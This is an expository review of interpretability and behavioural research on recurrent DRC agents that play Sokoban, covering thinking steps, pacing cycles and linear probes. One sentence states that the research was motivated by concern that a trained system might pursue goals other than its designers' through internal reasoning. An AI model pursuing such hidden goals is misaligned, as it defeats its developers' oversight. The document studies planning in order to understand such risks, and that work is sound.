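# Planning in recurrent Sokoban agents: what extra thinking time and edits to internal plans show

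## Sokoban, the recurrent agent and the evidence about it

Sokoban is a single-player puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box is on a marked target square. It is a common benchmark for planning programs because a careless push can make a level unsolvable many moves before this becomes apparent. Since 2019, researchers have also used it to study whether a neural network can learn to plan without a built-in planning procedure. Much of that work concerns a family of networks called the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), which learns the game by trial and error and carries an internal state from each move to the next.

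Experiments on trained DRCs have produced two findings that seem related. A DRC solves more levels when experimenters make it wait a few steps before its first move, so that it processes the same view of the board several times. Experimenters can also predict many of its later moves from its internal activations, and editing those activations often changes the moves to match the edits.

Neither finding implies the other. Extra thinking time could help a network that has no real plan, for instance if its internal state needs a few passes to settle before its reactions to the board become reliable. A network could also have a complete plan after a single pass, so that editing the plan would change its play but extra time would add nothing. It would help to know whether the plan improves during the extra time, and whether that improvement is why the network solves more levels.

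Most of the evidence comes from two separately trained networks, which complicates the comparison. The FAR.AI agent is named after the Berkeley research organisation that trained it, and the Cambridge agent was studied by a group centred on the University of Cambridge. (An agent is a program that chooses actions in an environment.) The two agents share a design but differ in their input, training time and penalty per step.

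### The game and its levels

At each step the player moves up, down, left or right. The player can push boxes but not pull them. Moving into a box pushes it one square in the same direction if the square beyond it is free. If a wall or another box is in the way, neither the player nor the box moves.

The ban on pulling makes some mistakes permanent. To push a box to the right, the player has to stand on its left. A box in the top left corner has wall on its left and above it, so the player can never push it out. A box against the outer wall can slide along that wall but never leave it, so the level is lost if there is no free target along the wall. Other mistakes are harder to spot. For example, pushing a box onto the nearest target right away may block the only route to another target.

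Joseph Culberson proved in 1997 that Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the puzzle. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) cites this result as a reason for studying the game. The result concerns boards of unlimited size, so it is a poor guide to how hard any particular small board is. Search time is a more practical measure for small boards. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) used A\*, a conventional search algorithm, to find optimal solutions to the levels used in this research, and a single level took from a few seconds to 15 minutes on one processor.

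Those levels come from Boxoban, a collection that DeepMind researchers released in 2018 (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, *boxoban levels*). Every level is a 10×10 grid with four boxes and four targets. The outermost squares are always wall, leaving an 8×8 playing area. The unfiltered set comes straight from an automatic level generator and contains 900,000 levels for training, 100,000 for validation and 1,000 for testing. The medium set has 450,000 training and 50,000 validation levels, and the hard set has 3,332 levels.

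In an appendix to *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) define "medium" and "hard" levels as those that trained networks failed to solve. For the medium set, they trained a small, one-layer version of their network and erased its memory before every move. It still solved about 95% of unfiltered levels. They then generated new levels and kept those it failed to solve in ten attempts. For the hard set, they trained a larger network on a mixture of unfiltered and medium levels until it solved about 85%. They then took the first 3,332 levels that this network failed to solve in ten attempts from a separate medium batch.

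The labels therefore rank levels by which network fails on them, and an unfiltered set can occasionally include a very difficult level. The medium set also selects for levels that a network with no memory between moves fails to solve. This makes it suitable for testing whether extra computation helps, but poorly suited to estimating how much it would help on ordinary levels.

### How the network computes a move

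A DRC first passes the board through an encoder made of convolutional layers. Each layer applies the same small set of weights at every square, computing new values from that square and its neighbours. The encoder's output keeps the shape of the board, with 32 numbers at each square. A channel is the grid of values formed by taking one of those numbers, such as the fifth, from every square.

The encoded board goes into a stack of ConvLSTM layers. An LSTM, short for long short-term memory, is a recurrent unit whose gates set how much old memory to keep and how much new content to let in. A ConvLSTM does the same thing with convolutions, so that its memory also has the shape of the board. Each layer keeps two such memories: a cell state *c*, and a hidden state *h* that it passes on to other layers. It updates them as follows:

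c′ = f ⊙ c + i ⊙ u

h′ = o ⊙ tanh(c′)

Here c′ and h′ are the new states, ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry, *u* is the candidate new content, and *f*, *i* and *o* are the forget, input and output gates. The layer computes all four from its inputs with 3×3 convolutions. In the original design, each gate lies between 0 and 1, and *u* between −1 and 1. The FAR.AI agent changes only the range of the output gate, which also runs from −1 to 1, so the gate can reverse the sign of what the layer passes on.

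Each layer takes in the encoded board, the current hidden state of the layer below and its own previous hidden state. The bottom layer instead receives the top layer's hidden state from the previous pass, along with the other two inputs. An extra channel marks the edge of the board.

Layers also receive a summary of the whole board through pool-and-inject. The network takes the mean and maximum of each channel of a layer's hidden state over all squares, mixes them linearly, and copies the result to every square on the next pass. Without pool-and-inject, a 3×3 convolution can carry information only one square further per layer. When Guez and colleagues removed it, the network learned more slowly at first but reached the same final performance. Removing the connection from the top layer to the bottom one made results more variable and slightly worse.

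One pass through the whole stack is a tick. A DRC(D,N) has D layers and makes N ticks for each step in the game. The weights differ from layer to layer but stay the same from tick to tick. Both the FAR.AI agent and the Cambridge agent are DRC(3,3) networks. If *F* stands for one tick, *s* for all the hidden and cell states together and *e* for the encoded board, the state after one game step is

s′ = F(F(F(s, e), e), e)

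Within a tick, the second layer takes the first layer's output as input, and the third takes the second's. The first layer then takes the third's output as input at the start of the next tick. The layers must therefore run one after another, so the agent performs 3 × 3 = 9 sequential layer computations for each move, using each layer's weights three times. The state carries over from one move to the next.

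In a thinking step, the network processes the same observation again, but its chosen action is not carried out. This adds nine layer computations but no new information about the board. With *k* thinking steps at the start of an episode, 9 × (k + 1) layer computations precede the first real move. That is 9 in normal play, 54 after five thinking steps and 63 after six. If the network plays better afterwards, the improvement must come either from how these computations change its internal state or from the wait preventing an early move it would otherwise have made.

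After the last tick, the network flattens the top layer's hidden state into a list of numbers and passes it to a layer of 256 units. That layer feeds the policy, or actor, which scores the available moves, and the critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. In the Cambridge agent, this final stage also receives the encoded board through a connection that bypasses the recurrent layers.

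For the FAR.AI agent the list has 10 × 10 × 32 = 3,200 entries, so connecting it to 256 units takes about 819,000 weights. That is well over half of the network's 1.29 million parameters, and it ties the agent to one board size, since a larger board would produce a longer list. (Guez and colleagues printed a figure of 2.04 million for their DRC(3,3). The FAR.AI group checked with them and learned that the two networks are of comparable size and that some of the printed counts were typographical errors.)

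### Training, rewards and the two agents

Both agents learned by model-free reinforcement learning, using the same algorithm, IMPALA. Training adjusts an agent's weights so that moves become more likely when they lead to more reward than the critic predicted. "Model-free" means that the agent has no built-in simulator for trying out moves before making them. Neither agent had a built-in search procedure or solved examples to learn from. Both trained only on the 900,000 unfiltered levels, so the medium and hard levels test how well they handle puzzles harder than most of those they trained on.

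| | FAR.AI agent | Cambridge agent |
|---|---|---|
| Studied by | Taufeeque and colleagues | Bush and colleagues |
| Input | 10×10 RGB image, one pixel per square | 8×8×7 symbolic array, outer wall left out |
| Available actions | four moves | four moves, or staying put |
| Reward per step | −0.1 | −0.01 |
| Training length | 2.003 billion steps | 250 million steps |
| Unfiltered test levels solved | 99.3% | 97.3% |

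The seven values per square in the Cambridge agent's input indicate whether the square holds a wall, empty floor, a box, the player, an empty target, a box on a target or the player on a target. The FAR.AI agent receives the same information as coloured pixels. Training lasted 2.003 billion steps because of a rounding error that the team noticed only after training had finished.

All the studies report the same main rewards: 1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off, and 10 for completing the level. They differ on the penalty for each step. Guez and colleagues (2019) give 0.01 in their appendix, and the Cambridge agent was trained with that figure. The FAR.AI group reports 0.1, although it describes its setup as closely following the 2019 one. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) also report 0.1 in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, a later study of the same network.

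The FAR.AI results support a step penalty of 0.1 rather than 0.01. A solved level earns 14 points before penalties, 4 for the boxes and 10 for finishing. The agent solved nearly all the unfiltered test levels and averaged a return of 10.52, so step penalties must have removed roughly 3.4 points per level. At 0.1 per step, that is about 34 steps, close to the median solution length of 30 in the unfiltered training set. At 0.01, it would be about 340 steps, but episodes end after 120.

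The difference between the agents in how much they lose by waiting is smaller than the tenfold difference in their step penalties. Both teams also trained with a discount of 0.97, so a reward that arrives one step later counts for 3% less. At 30 steps from the end, the 10 points for finishing are worth about 4, and one step of delay takes off another 0.12. This roughly doubles the loss from a wasted step for the FAR.AI agent and accounts for most of that loss for the Cambridge agent.

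The difference in available actions matters as much. The Cambridge agent can stay where it is, but the FAR.AI agent has to try to move at every step. To gain thinking time without touching a box, it has to walk around or bump into a wall.

For comparison, the FAR.AI group also trained a ResNet, a convolutional network with nine blocks and 3.07 million parameters that follows a design from the 2019 paper. It has no recurrence, so it carries nothing over from one move to the next and cannot use thinking steps. It solved 59.4% of medium validation levels, while the FAR.AI agent solved 76.6%.

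### How the evidence accumulated

On many definitions, an agent plans only if it uses an explicit model of its environment, which would rule out a model-free network such as the DRC. When Guez and colleagues introduced the DRC in 2019, they took what they called a behaviourist approach and asked whether their networks acted as a planner would. They looked for generalisation to new levels, efficient learning from limited data, and better results with more time to compute. The DRC did well on all three, and forcing it to wait raised its success on medium levels by about 5%. These tests did not show how the network produced its behaviour, and it might still have been using a collection of elaborate rules of thumb.

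FAR.AI took up the question in July 2024 with its own network, which it released publicly. Its interest came from AI safety, where one worry is that a trained system might use internal reasoning to pursue goals other than those its designers trained for. A small network that really plans would be a convenient place to study this. In *Pacing Outside the Box*, a summary dated July 23, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) reported that extra time at the start helped their agent too, and that on harder levels it often paced around before starting on the puzzle. These first results were still behavioural. The version of the summary posted on the forum LessWrong describes the method as "black-box", meaning that the team drew its conclusions from the agent's play without examining the network's internals.

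In a paper published at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2025, Bush and colleagues trained probes on the Cambridge agent's activations. These probes are simple linear classifiers that predict future moves. The researchers then used what the probes had learned to steer the agent onto routes it would not otherwise have taken. They also confirmed that this agent benefits from thinking steps, so both findings come from the same network.

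The FAR.AI group later added probes and interventions on its agent to the 2025 version of *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, which had earlier covered waiting and pacing. The FAR.AI and Cambridge lines of research largely agree, but they are not fully independent. The FAR.AI probes use the square-by-square design from the Cambridge work, and Adrià Garriga-Alonso of FAR.AI co-wrote papers in both.

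The most recent study, which Taufeeque and colleagues first released in June 2025 and published at ICLR in 2026, analyses the FAR.AI agent's weights. It traces how the agent stores its future moves in particular channels and how the connections between those channels lengthen, prune and choose among paths. The detailed analysis covers a single trained network, though the team reports finding the same main structures in four others trained from different random starting points. No comparable account of the Cambridge agent's weights exists, so explaining its behaviour in those terms requires assuming that two networks with the same architecture, trained on the same levels, learned much the same solution.

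## Extra thinking steps and what they change in play

The size of the gain that DRCs get from thinking steps is well established, but its cause is harder to infer from play alone.

### The test and the reasoning behind it

Let *G* stand for the three ticks that make up one game step, *s₀* for the blank internal state at the start of an episode, and *e₀* for the encoded opening position. In normal play, the first move comes from the state G(s₀, e₀). After *n* thinking steps, it comes from

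G(G(… G(s₀, e₀) …, e₀), e₀), with *G* applied n + 1 times.

The thinking-time gain is the share of levels solved with *n* thinking steps minus the share solved with none.

Guez and colleagues gave their agent extra thinking steps by replacing its first few actions with "no-ops", which leave the board unchanged. The FAR.AI agent has no such action, so its experimenters fed it the first observation again. The network's computation is the same either way.

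Guez and colleagues used the test as one of three behavioural measures of planning, alongside generalisation and data efficiency. They objected to definitions of planning that require an explicit model, because these describe a mechanism, when what matters may be the foresight it produces. If a deep network learned to imitate a planner almost perfectly, it might not count as planning under a definition based on mechanism, even though it would play just as well.

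The argument for treating generalisation as a sign of planning is that a puzzle has too many possible layouts for a simple learned function to cover, whereas a planner can work out a solution for each layout. Guez and colleagues tested their networks on levels with more boxes than they had trained on. With seven boxes, the success rate of a DRC(3,3) fell by 3.5%, and that of the smaller DRC(1,1) fell by 18.5%. The published drop for I2A, an agent designed to simulate future moves, was 34%.

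Data efficiency matters because a game's rules are often easier to learn than the value of every position. After training on only 10,000 levels, the DRC(3,3) had a 6.5-point gap between its success rates on training levels and new ones, compared with 33.5 points for the DRC(1,1).

Both results could also come from a network design that suits grid puzzles. Guez and colleagues tried replacing the ConvLSTM layers with ordinary LSTMs, whose memory is a list of numbers with no grid shape. Recurrence alone was clearly not enough, since even with three layers and three ticks, this network solved only 74% of unfiltered test levels after a billion training steps, against 99% for the DRC(3,3).

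Recurrent networks do not clearly generalise better to harder levels than non-recurrent ones. *Planning behavior in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave, 2024) compared the recurrent FAR.AI agent with the team's non-recurrent ResNet. Fully trained, the FAR.AI agent solved 42.8% of hard levels and the ResNet 26.2%. But the FAR.AI agent was also better on unfiltered levels, and when the team compared training snapshots with equal success on those, the two networks did roughly as well as each other on harder levels. When both solved 95.4% of unfiltered levels, the ResNet solved 50.0% of medium levels and the FAR.AI agent 47.9%. When both solved 97.9%, the FAR.AI agent solved 66.6% of medium levels and the ResNet 59.4%.

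Giving a network extra time to think is a more specific test, because it compares the network with itself. Guez and colleagues expected the extra time to matter most where wrong decisions are irreversible, as they often are in Sokoban.

### The size of the gain

Guez and colleagues obtained their gain of about 5 points by forcing five networks to take up to ten no-ops at the start of each episode, testing them all on the same 5,000 medium levels. A plain LSTM did not improve, so waiting does not automatically help every recurrent network. However, the LSTM is an imperfect comparison because it was a much weaker player to begin with.

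The FAR.AI team repeated the test on all 50,000 medium validation levels, with waits of between 0 and 16 steps. Success rose from 76.6% with no thinking steps to a peak of 81.3% with six, a gain of 4.7 points. Beyond six steps it levelled off or declined slightly. (In their later study of the network's weights, Taufeeque and colleagues attribute a 4.7-point gain to showing the first observation ten times, but the original measurement puts it at six thinking steps.)

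Bush and colleagues gave the Cambridge agent up to five thinking steps on 1,000 medium and 1,000 hard levels, and it improved on both sets. They also tested two networks of different shapes, each trained for 100 million steps. A DRC(9,1), with nine layers and one tick per move, solved an extra 5.3% of medium levels after five thinking steps. A DRC(1,9), with one layer and nine ticks per move, solved an extra 0.8%.

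Five thinking steps add 45 layer computations to either network, so the amount of extra computation cannot explain the difference. One possible explanation is that, in normal play, the DRC(1,9) makes nine passes through its recurrent stack before its first move, while the DRC(9,1) makes only one. The DRC(1,9) may also be less able to make use of extra time, since it has far fewer weights and solves 84.9% of unseen levels, compared with 94.2% for the DRC(9,1).

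### Levels gained, lost and shortened

Extra thinking steps improve the results on some levels and worsen them on others, for a net gain of under five points. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues sorted the medium levels by comparing the FAR.AI agent's results with six thinking steps and with none. "Return" here means the total reward for the level.

| Result with six thinking steps | Share of levels | Solved without thinking steps? | Solved with them? |
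|---|---|---|---|
| Newly solved | 6.87% | No | Yes |
| Newly lost | 2.23% | Yes | No |
| Solved both times, better return | 18.98% | Yes | Yes |
| Solved both times, same return | 50.16% | Yes | Yes |
| Solved both times, worse return | 5.26% | Yes | Yes |
| Failed both times, same or better return | 15.14% | No | No |
| Failed both times, worse return | 1.36% | No | No |

The levels solved both times make up 18.98 + 50.16 + 5.26 = 74.40% of the total. Adding the newly lost levels gives the success rate without thinking steps, 76.63%. Adding the newly solved levels instead gives the rate with thinking steps, 81.27%. The difference of 4.64 points matches the headline result apart from rounding.

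The percentages are shares of all levels. The newly solved levels are 29% of those the agent originally failed, and the newly lost levels are 3% of those it originally solved. Gains outnumbered losses by three to one, whereas they should have been about equal if the wait had merely disturbed the agent's choices at random. With 50,000 levels, the standard error of the net gain is only about 0.13 points, so chance differences between levels cannot explain the gain.

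On a solved level, a higher return means a shorter solution, because the rewards other than the step penalty always add up to 14 (pushing a box off a target and back on cancels out). Of the levels solved both with and without extra thinking, about a quarter had shorter solutions with it, two thirds had solutions of the same length, and 7% had longer ones.

These returns apparently leave out the penalty for waiting. Six steps at 0.1 each would lower the return by 0.6, so if the team had included them, an equal return would mean that the agent had saved exactly six moves. That is very unlikely to have happened on half of all levels.

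The penalty for waiting helps explain why training might produce an agent that acts too soon. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues suggest that the agent may earn more on average by being "impatient", solving most levels quickly but ruining a few. The training rewards make this plausible. The agent fails only 0.7% of unfiltered test levels, which resemble its training levels. Turning a complete failure into a quick success is worth at most about 26 points, so rescuing every failed level would add less than 0.2 points per level on average. Waiting six steps on every level would subtract 0.6. An agent could still gain by waiting only where it needs to, as its habit of pacing before some levels suggests.

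### What the agent does differently

If impatience causes some failures, it should affect when the agent places its boxes. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues measured how many steps the agent took to get each of its four boxes onto a target. Across all levels, every box arrived sooner on average after thinking steps. On levels that the agent solved with six thinking steps but not without them, thinking steps made the first three boxes arrive later and the fourth sooner. Without thinking steps, the agent placed its early boxes too quickly on these levels, in ways that left the puzzle unsolved.

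The result for the first box is the most informative, because the agent may never place its third box on a failed level, and the team left missing placements out of the averages. A failed level never has all four boxes on targets at once, so the unaided agent could have placed a fourth box only if it had already moved another off its target. The finding that the fourth box reaches a target sooner therefore probably rests on a small and unusual group of levels.

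Garriga-Alonso and colleagues also describe individual levels, each chosen from the first ten examples of its category. In one level that the agent solves only with extra thinking steps, the boxes are labeled A, B, C and D, and their targets have the matching lower-case letters. Without thinking steps, the agent first pushes C one square to the right. It then goes back to push A onto its target, but by this point it can no longer get B to target b. It places C and D, then stays mostly still and fails the level. After six thinking steps, it pushes A onto its target first and goes on to solve the level. The agent can still solve the level if it moves C after dealing with A.

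In another Sokoban level, extra thinking makes the agent's solution longer. Without it, the agent pushes box C part of the way, places A and B, then finishes C on its way back and places D. This order is efficient because C lies on the agent's route. After thinking, the agent places B first and has to walk back to A before continuing with C and D. Both attempts solve the level, but the walk from B to A makes the second one longer. Extra thinking steps therefore do not reliably bring the agent closer to the shortest solution.

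### From better play to planning

The argument from these results to planning can be set out in four premises:

1. An agent that plans can usually improve its plan if it has more computation before it commits to a move.
2. Thinking steps give the agent more computation without giving it new information or changing the board.
3. DRCs solve more levels after thinking steps.
4. Planning explains this improvement better than any other process does.

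Bush and colleagues rely on the first premise when they describe the gain as planning-like behaviour, since a planner could use the extra time to refine its plan. The word "usually" is necessary in that premise because a planner may already have finished planning. On unfiltered levels, for example, the FAR.AI agent could gain at most 0.7 points, so a lack of improvement there would be little evidence against planning.

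The second premise is true, but waiting also postpones the first push and moves the network's internal state away from its blank starting point. The third premise is well established for several networks from three research groups.

The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise. Guez and colleagues can largely do without it, because they count making good use of extra time as part of behaving like a planner. But anyone who wants to know whether the agent considers future moves internally needs it. Bush and colleagues themselves note that other mechanisms could produce the same behaviour. Three alternatives deserve attention.

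**Delay without better decisions.** Waiting can help only if the agent's internal state changes in the meantime, so postponing a hasty push cannot be the whole explanation. The board looks the same after the wait. If the internal state were also the same, the network would give every move the same score as before and would be just as likely to make the hasty push six steps later.

The placement times count against one crude explanation of that change, which is that the network starts each level with a general bias towards pushing boxes that fades with each pass. This should make the agent slower to place boxes on most levels, but the average times for all four boxes fell. The agent became slower with its early boxes specifically on the levels it solved only with extra thinking steps.

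The network's state is blank only at the start of an episode, so it trains mostly on states that earlier passes have already filled. Its first few outputs may be unreliable for that reason alone. The DRC(9,1) gains a lot from extra thinking steps, which fits this explanation well because it otherwise makes only one pass before its first move.

The FAR.AI and Cambridge agents perform nine layer computations before the first move. These can carry information nine squares in any direction, including diagonally, which is enough to cross the 8×8 playing area even without pool-and-inject. For these agents, this rules out the simplest version of the idea, which is that information has not yet had time to cross the board.

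A fixed warm-up period is harder to rule out. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues found that levels the FAR.AI agent first solved after more thinking steps tended to have longer optimal solutions. If every level needed the same warm-up, one might expect no such relationship. This is only weak evidence against a fixed warm-up, since longer puzzles may require a better-settled state. In a later version of the paper, the team also reports that a DRC(1,1) benefits from thinking steps without showing this trend.

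Settling is itself a form of planning if the agent keeps a record of the moves it will make, and that record settles because the agent discards moves that would not work.

Extra thinking steps may give the agent a better heuristic. Repeating the same layers makes the network effectively deeper, so it may recognise more complicated patterns without considering any sequence of moves. For example, each pass could extend a map of the squares from which a box can no longer reach a target. A more complete map might help the agent avoid pushing C too early in the rescued level. This process would help most on difficult levels and stop helping once the map stopped changing. Errors in the map could also cause occasional losses.

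The behavioural data cannot rule out this last explanation, because an agent with a good map of dangerous squares could make the same first push as an agent with a planned sequence of moves. The data do show that thinking steps change the internal state in a way that depends on the puzzle and improves some of the agent's earliest decisions.

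## Pacing before the first push

The FAR.AI agent sometimes delays its first push even when it isn't made to wait. On one medium level, Taufeeque and colleagues saw it walk to a square labelled y, up to target c, down to another square labelled z, and back to y and z before starting on the puzzle. When given six thinking steps first, it went straight to the first box.

Detours like this contain cycles. A cycle is a run of moves that starts and ends in the same game state and touches no box, so only the network's internal state changes. The shortest cycle is a single bump into a wall. The FAR.AI team's formal definition requires only that the game state be the same, so it also covers loops in which the agent pushes a box away and later pushes it back. A cycle cannot help the team's ResNet, because it has no memory.

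### What a cycle costs

It is odd that these cycles survive training, because the FAR.AI agent loses 0.1 points at every step and the discount factor of 0.97 shrinks any reward that a detour delays. For example, a level might take 30 moves, with boxes reaching their targets on moves 8, 15, 22 and 30. The agent is trained to maximise the discounted total, in which a reward on move *t* is multiplied by 0.97^(t−1).

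| Outcome | Plain total | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|
| Solved in 30 moves | 11.0 | 4.54 |
| Solved in 34 moves, after a four-step cycle | 10.6 | 3.64 |
| Three boxes placed, level unfinished after 120 steps | −9.0 | −1.26 |

The cycle lowers the undiscounted return by 4 × 0.1 = 0.4. It lowers the discounted return by 0.90, of which 0.38 comes from step penalties and 0.52 from delaying all later rewards. With the step penalty of 0.01 that Guez and colleagues used, the reduction in discounted return would still be about 0.77.

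Without discounting, failing to finish a level lowers the agent's total reward by 20 points: 10 for completing the level, 1 for the last box and 9 in penalties for the 90 extra steps. With discounting, the loss is 5.8 points. A four-step cycle would offset the undiscounted reward lost to its extra steps if it raised the chance of solving the level by about 2 percentage points. With discounting, it would have to raise that chance by about 11 percentage points on a level the agent has an even chance of solving, and by about 15 on one it solves 80% of the time.

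Hanna and Corrado (2025), in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, analyse this kind of trade-off in general terms. They consider agents that can take "thought actions", which change an internal state but yield no reward and leave the environment unchanged. They prove that an optimal policy never takes one, because a policy that did would eventually have to choose a real action and would get more reward by choosing it immediately.

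An imperfect policy can still gain by thinking if the new internal state leads to better choices. Let v(s, τ) be the value of playing on from board *s* with internal state τ, and let τ′ be the internal state after a four-step cycle. Adding Sokoban's step penalty to Hanna and Corrado's condition, the cycle is worthwhile if

−0.38 + 0.885 × v(s, τ′) > v(s, τ)

The agent should stop thinking when the expected improvement from more thinking is smaller than the penalty for delay. Hanna and Corrado's proof about optimal policies assumes that a policy can choose the best action for every combination of board and internal state. A small network with nine layer computations per move cannot do that for every Sokoban level, so even the best version of the network that training can reach might still pace.

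### Three meanings of "pacing in order to think"

The statement that the agent paces in order to think could mean any of the following:

1. The extra time helps. The passes that the network makes during a cycle improve its later play.
2. Training selected the habit because it helps. Pacing at these moments led to more reward, so training strengthened it.
3. The agent represents that it needs time. Something in its internal state signals that it is not ready, and this signal triggers the pacing.

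One of these claims can be true when another is false. The extra time might help even if the agent wanders for some unrelated reason. Training might also favour wandering on difficult boards without producing any internal signal that more time is needed.

### Removing and replacing cycles

The FAR.AI team recorded the agent's cycles on medium validation levels. Any square on a loop can serve as the start of a cycle, so the team merged overlapping cycles that visited the same states. This left 13,702 cycles, most of which started in the first five steps. The slides *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, give a median starting step of 4 and a mean of 8.3.

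Six forced thinking steps removed about 75% of the cycles that otherwise occurred in the first five steps. In the team's smaller DRC(1,1), extra thinking steps removed about 60%. These results suggest that waiting can serve the same purpose as walking in a circle. However, thinking steps would also reduce wandering in an agent that wandered only because its internal state had not yet settled.

A second test covered cycles at any point in an episode. Wherever the agent had walked a cycle of *N* steps, the team replaced the cycle with *N* thinking steps and then let the agent continue. Both versions end with the same board and the player on the same square, after the same number of passes through the network. The only difference is that the network's input shows the player moving in one version and standing still in the other.

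In 86.74% of cases, the agent did not start a new cycle immediately after the thinking steps, and in 82.39% it started none during the next *N* steps. Taufeeque and colleagues, in *Pacing Outside the Box*, take the second figure as confirmation that the network uses cycles to form a plan. That conclusion is too strong because the test selects moments when the agent was about to walk in a circle, so almost any disturbance to its internal state might have stopped it. The figures also do not show what the network computes during the wait.

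In at least 60% of levels, the agent spent at least 30 steps on the same trajectory it had followed after walking the cycle. Thirty steps is about the length of a typical optimal solution in the unfiltered training set, so the match often covers much of the solution. These later moves are more informative because an arbitrary disturbance would be less likely to leave so much of the agent's play unchanged.

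The replacement test shows only that waiting can substitute for walking. It doesn't show that the extra time helps, because a strong player might choose the same solution without it. The benefit of forced thinking steps makes it likely that the time is useful, but a more direct test would be to block the looping move without adding thinking steps and check whether the agent makes more mistakes.

The matching trajectories also count against the idea that the agent needs the particular moves in the loop. This idea is plausible because moves can act as signals to a network with memory. Hanna and Corrado trained agents to visit two corners of a small grid in order, starting from a network that had learned to walk to each corner separately. Some agents could output special symbols that triggered one of these learned behaviours. Agents without the symbols also began to learn the task, but more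 slowly, by using ordinary moves as triggers. For example, after moving down two or three times, an agent tended to keep heading for the bottom corner. Thinking steps contain no such moves, so where the Sokoban agent continues identically after them, it probably did not need the moves in the loop as a signal.

### Cycles with other causes

Some cycles are probably accidental. On open floor, an agent that chose among the four directions at random would reverse its previous move a quarter of the time and complete a two-step cycle. An agent with no clear preference would produce many such short cycles without gaining anything. The FAR.AI team suggests that accidental cycles are more common in the DRC(1,1), because thinking steps remove a smaller share of its cycles.

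Wavering between equally good routes is another source of pacing. On a level the team built with two such routes, the FAR.AI agent took three steps to the right, then came back and went left. Thinking steps could remove this kind of cycle by giving the network time to settle on a route before it moves, so a cycle's disappearance when thinking steps are added doesn't show whether the agent was wavering or had learned to wait. Wavering may even be useful if the network would otherwise commit to the wrong route.

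The agent may also walk in circles after it has made a level unsolvable. Once it can gain no more rewards from the boxes, every move carries the same 0.1 penalty, so training does not discourage circling. An agent that keeps circling is likely to start another loop soon after thinking steps replace the first. Such loops may account for some of the 17.6% of cases in which a new cycle began within *N* steps.

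The starting times suggest that late circling is not the main source of the 13,702 cycles. Their mean starting step is 8.3, so at most about a fifth could have started at step 40 or later. However, a bad push can make a level unsolvable well before then. Merging also counts a repeated loop only once, so unsolvable levels could account for a larger share of the steps spent in cycles than of the cycles themselves.

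In rare cases, the agent also fails by looping while it moves boxes. On one medium training level, it repeatedly puts a box on a target, removes it and puts another box on the same target. This fits the team's formal definition of a cycle whenever the same game state recurs, but it is unrelated to waiting before the first push.

Hanna and Corrado also point out that an agent might "think" only to postpone a penalty. They rule this out in their model by assuming that rewards are never negative. Sokoban has negative rewards, but pacing incurs them too. Pacing forever would have a discounted value of −0.1 / 0.03, or about −3.3. Postponement alone would therefore be worthwhile only if playing on had an even lower expected return, which is not the case on a level the agent is likely to solve.

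### Retraining with a cheaper way to wait

If training selected pacing because it gives agents time, they should switch to a way of waiting with a smaller penalty when one is available. To test this, the FAR.AI team trained new DRC(3,3) networks with an added no-op action. Ordinary moves still carried a penalty of 0.1, while the penalty for the no-op was 0.05, 0.07, 0.09 or 0.1, depending on the version. The team trained each version for 800 million steps with three random seeds.

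No-ops count as cycle steps because they start and end in the same game state. As the penalty for no-ops fell, they made up a larger share of cycle steps, while the total number of cycle steps stayed roughly constant. This is the best evidence that training selected for pacing because it provides thinking time. If cycles came only from accidents or wavering, we would not expect standing still to replace walking.

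The total amount of waiting changed little, which is not very surprising because the no-op reduces only the step penalty, not the loss from delaying later rewards. In the 30-move example, one step of waiting lowers the discounted return by about 0.24, of which 0.10 is the penalty. Halving the penalty reduces the loss to about 0.19, only a fifth less.

Levels the agent can no longer solve could also explain this pattern. The agent still has to take the remaining steps on such a level, and no-ops carry a smaller penalty than walking. It would therefore replace walking with no-ops even if it had no use for more thinking time, and the total number of cycle steps could stay the same. The result is evidence about thinking only to the extent that the counted steps come from levels the agent can still solve. Counting only the steps before the first push would largely avoid this problem.

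The retrained agents' success rates also varied, from 70% to 60%, though the team describes them as similar. That ten-point range is about twice the 4.7-point gain that the FAR.AI agent gets from thinking steps. Agents that differ this much may need different amounts of time, and they fail different numbers of levels. The total waiting time could therefore stay constant even if the useful share of it changed.

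The FAR.AI agent's training history is consistent with selection but is weaker evidence for it. The benefit of eight forced thinking steps appeared within the first 70 million training steps, then grew on hard levels and shrank on medium ones. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that medium levels became easier for the agent and that it learned to pace when it needed time to think.

A toy example from Hanna and Corrado shows a similar progression. Their agent first learned to think before moving towards a goal, later did so only when far from it, and finally stopped thinking altogether. One could test the Sokoban team's suggestion by counting cycles at successive stages of training. If the Sokoban agent learned to take its own thinking time, useful pacing on medium levels should have become more common as the benefit of forced steps shrank.

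### Does the agent represent that it needs time?

The removal, replacement and retraining tests do not address this claim, but some of the FAR.AI team's descriptions suggest it. In their study of the network's weights, Taufeeque and colleagues write that the policy "seeks test-time compute when needed", and the earlier paper describes the agent as deliberately using more computation.

A simpler process could produce pacing at the right moments. Suppose several directions start with similar scores on a difficult board, and small changes in the network's state keep changing which one scores highest. The agent would move back and forth near its starting square until one direction scored clearly higher. It would pace for longer on boards that took longer to work out, without any separate signal that it needed time. Training could strengthen this tendency if pacing prevented enough bad pushes.

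The available evidence gives little support for a separate signal that the agent needs more time. The team's probe for whether the agent was in a cycle did only modestly better than always answering yes. But being in a cycle is different from needing more time, so this result does not rule out such a signal. A better test would be to find activity that predicts pacing before it begins, then edit that activity to see whether the agent waits on an easy level or pushes immediately on a hard one.

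## Reading future moves from the network's hidden state

To find out whether an agent has worked out its later moves in advance, researchers have to examine its activations. The Cambridge and FAR.AI teams both did this with linear probes, and the FAR.AI team later found individual channels that hold much of the same information.

### Linear probes and F1 scores

A linear probe takes some of a network's activations as input and predicts a label. Experimenters train it on recorded activations and leave the network itself unchanged. If *g* is the list of activations, the probe gives each possible label *k* a score,

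score(k) = w_k · g

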